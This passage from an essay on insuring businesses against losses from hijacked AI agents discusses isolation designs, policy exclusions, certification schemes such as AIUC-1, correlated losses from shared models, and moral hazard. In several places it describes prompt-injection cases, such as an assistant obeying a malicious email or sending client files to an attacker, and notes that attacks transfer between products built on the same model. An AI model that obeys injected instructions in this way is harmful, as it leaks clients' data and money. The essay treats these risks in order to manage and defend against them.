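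*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers charge less to cover designs such as CaMeL than to cover filters that a creative attacker can get past, though it adds that such strict controls may be excessive in low-risk sectors. Its full plan has eight parts, including a shared incident database, standard policy wording, and regular attack tests in place of yearly questionnaires. Trout and colleagues think large companies could buy coverage worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates on the plan. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would profit from such a market, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers.

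A premium can reflect only the losses that the insured party would otherwise pay. If the vendor's contract limits its liability to $14,400 for a $500,000 leak, its own liability policy will be cheap whether or not it builds isolation. The premium of the firm that bought the product depends much more on isolation, but this influences the vendor only when firms choose between products. Neither premium reflects harm to the firm's clients unless they can successfully claim for it. Insurance can make liability more predictable, and insurers can respond to that liability with advice and discounts, but insurance adds little where no one is liable.

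Vendors could also sell the guarantee themselves. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their ability to insure the results of an agent's work, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A vendor that promised to cover losses from hijackings would bear more of the harm, and buyers could infer something about its defenses from the promise, as with the guarantees that Akerlof described. The promise is worth little if the vendor couldn't afford to keep it, so large buyers might also require the vendor to carry insurance.

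### Exclusions and early policies

Most policies don't yet provide such a signal. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026 came from policies whose wording never mentions AI. An accounting firm's cyber policy might cover losses caused by a hijacked assistant, or the insurer might deny the claim, arguing that nobody broke into the network because the assistant sent the files itself. Since the insurer never asked about the assistant, the firm pays the same premium whether or not the assistant is isolated.

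Insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions. Regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such exclusions. An exclusion gives an insured firm a reason to be careful, because the firm bears the whole loss, but it doesn't help the firm work out which agent is safer.

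A few specialists sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began offering liability coverage through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits currently available at $50 million and describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Other insurers add AI coverage to existing cyber policies, often with a lower limit for AI losses.

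### What the certificates test

Insurers and large buyers can save work by accepting a certificate. Trout and colleagues compare the main schemes:

| Scheme | Kind | Revised | Attack or reliability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Certificate for an organization's management of AI | Probably about every five years | Required, with no pass mark |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework, no certificate | Every few years | Recommended, with no pass mark |
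| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Certificate focused on cybersecurity | Unknown | Required, with no pass mark |
| AIUC-1, from AIUC | Certificate for AI agents | Quarterly | Quarterly, with minimum scores |

AIUC-1 is the closest to the sample requirement. An outside auditor checks the vendor's technical controls, operations and legal policies every year, and the agent has to reach set scores in quarterly tests. But AIUC-1 doesn't cover the companies that supply the model or the cloud service, so a certified agent relies partly on systems the auditor doesn't examine. A buyer should also ask whether the testers adapted their attacks to the product, and how much legitimate work the agent completed with the same settings.

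AIUC employees helped write this comparison of their own standard, AIUC-1, with its competitors. They disclosed the conflict and listed AIUC-1's disadvantages, such as its greater burden on companies, and the other co-authors took no position on its merits. AIUC's business model could be a strength or a weakness. A certifier has good reason to be strict if it pays claims when the agents it certified fail, but less reason if it collects fees while other insurers pay the claims.

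### Scarce data, shared flaws and careless customers

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but there are few records of losses from prompt injection. Trout and colleagues point out that public incident databases rarely include dollar amounts and that agents often appear to work normally while failing. Data also goes out of date within months as the products change. They want insurers to use test results in place of loss history, and note that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated the frequency of serious accidents fairly well with very little data.

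Laboratory tests don't measure how many attacks a firm will face, though. An attack that works 1 percent of the time would succeed about once a decade against a firm that receives ten attempts a year, but ten times a year against one that receives a thousand. Unlike a reactor's accident rate, the number of attempts will grow if criminals find attacks profitable. Insurers can probably use tests to rank agents long before they can set an accurate price.

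The second difficulty is that one flaw can affect many customers at once, because three companies supply more than 80 percent of the models businesses use. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $500,000 loss, so it expects to pay $50 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will usually pay between $40 million and $60 million. If they all come from a single flaw in a shared model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other. It would need to hold that $5 billion in reserve, 100 times its average yearly payout, and customers would have to cover the cost of that capital.

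One prompt-injection attack could plausibly hit many products at once, since attacks transfer well between products that use the same model. But providers can also repair a model for everyone at once, and researchers have demonstrated self-spreading injections only as proofs of concept. The risk of simultaneous losses also strengthens the case for isolation. If an attacker finds a weakness in the model, training fails in every product that relies on it, while a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts still holds. An insurer therefore has a reason to discount premiums for isolation by more than the drop in average losses would justify.

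For now, insurers keep coverage limits low and exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. That exclusion could remove most of the protection against prompt injection, so a firm's policy for its agents may be worth much less than the firm expected. If an assistant obeys a malicious email, the insurer can blame the model's weakness, and the firm can blame the vendor for giving a weak model too much access. Trout and colleagues accept that settling such disputes requires detailed logs.

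Insurance also makes customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In the liability example, the accounting firm could spend $50 a year to block the assistant's access to old tax returns and prevent $100 of expected loss. A fully insured firm would save nothing by doing so. Even if the firm had to pay a fifth of every loss itself, it would save only $20, so it still wouldn't spend the $50. The insurer has to make the precaution a condition of coverage or reduce the premium by more than $50.

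The insurer then has to check that the firm keeps its promise. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could report which safeguards a customer has turned on, how often its agents take high-impact actions, and whether its approval steps work as designed. These reports would show if an employee had switched off confirmation, but they would also give insurers a detailed view of the firm's work. Conditions can also be badly chosen. If a policy requires a person to approve every action, the firm has to keep approval prompts that hardly anyone reads, and the insurer gains a reason to refuse claims.

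### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have faced the same problems for about thirty years. Many relied on yearly questionnaires, which customers often answered wrongly and which soon went out of date. They kept their loss data to themselves and used inconsistent policy wording. When competition was strong, they asked less of customers to win their business. Coverage is still thin. According to estimates collected by Trout and colleagues, insurance pays for between 1 and 10 percent of all cyber losses, and for only 28 percent of the loss from an average breach at an insured company.

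Some evidence suggests that the better insurers reduce losses. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. The gap in this ratio between the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. In Germany, losses at insured companies rose by around 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent.

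Trout and colleagues conclude that selecting customers carefully, requiring security controls and giving advice all helped, and that accurate pricing can't explain the whole difference. But an insurer can also lower its loss ratio just by turning away careless companies, which remain as easy to attack as before. The German companies that bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Scholars have generally doubted that cyber insurance improves security much, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurers can pay a ransom.

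Anesthesiology is a better precedent. From the 1980s, American anesthesiologists studied their insurers' closed malpractice claims to develop safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training probably contributed. Unlike AI vendors, however, anesthesiologists did not face attackers looking for ways around the new practices.

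The clearest success in cyber insurance is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Insurers made it a common condition of coverage, but mostly after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. It was cheap, barely interfered with work, and was easy for insurers to verify. Full isolation of an agent has none of these advantages, so insurers will probably start by demanding limits that have most of them, such as a list of approved payment recipients or a rule that the assistant can't email client files to a new address.
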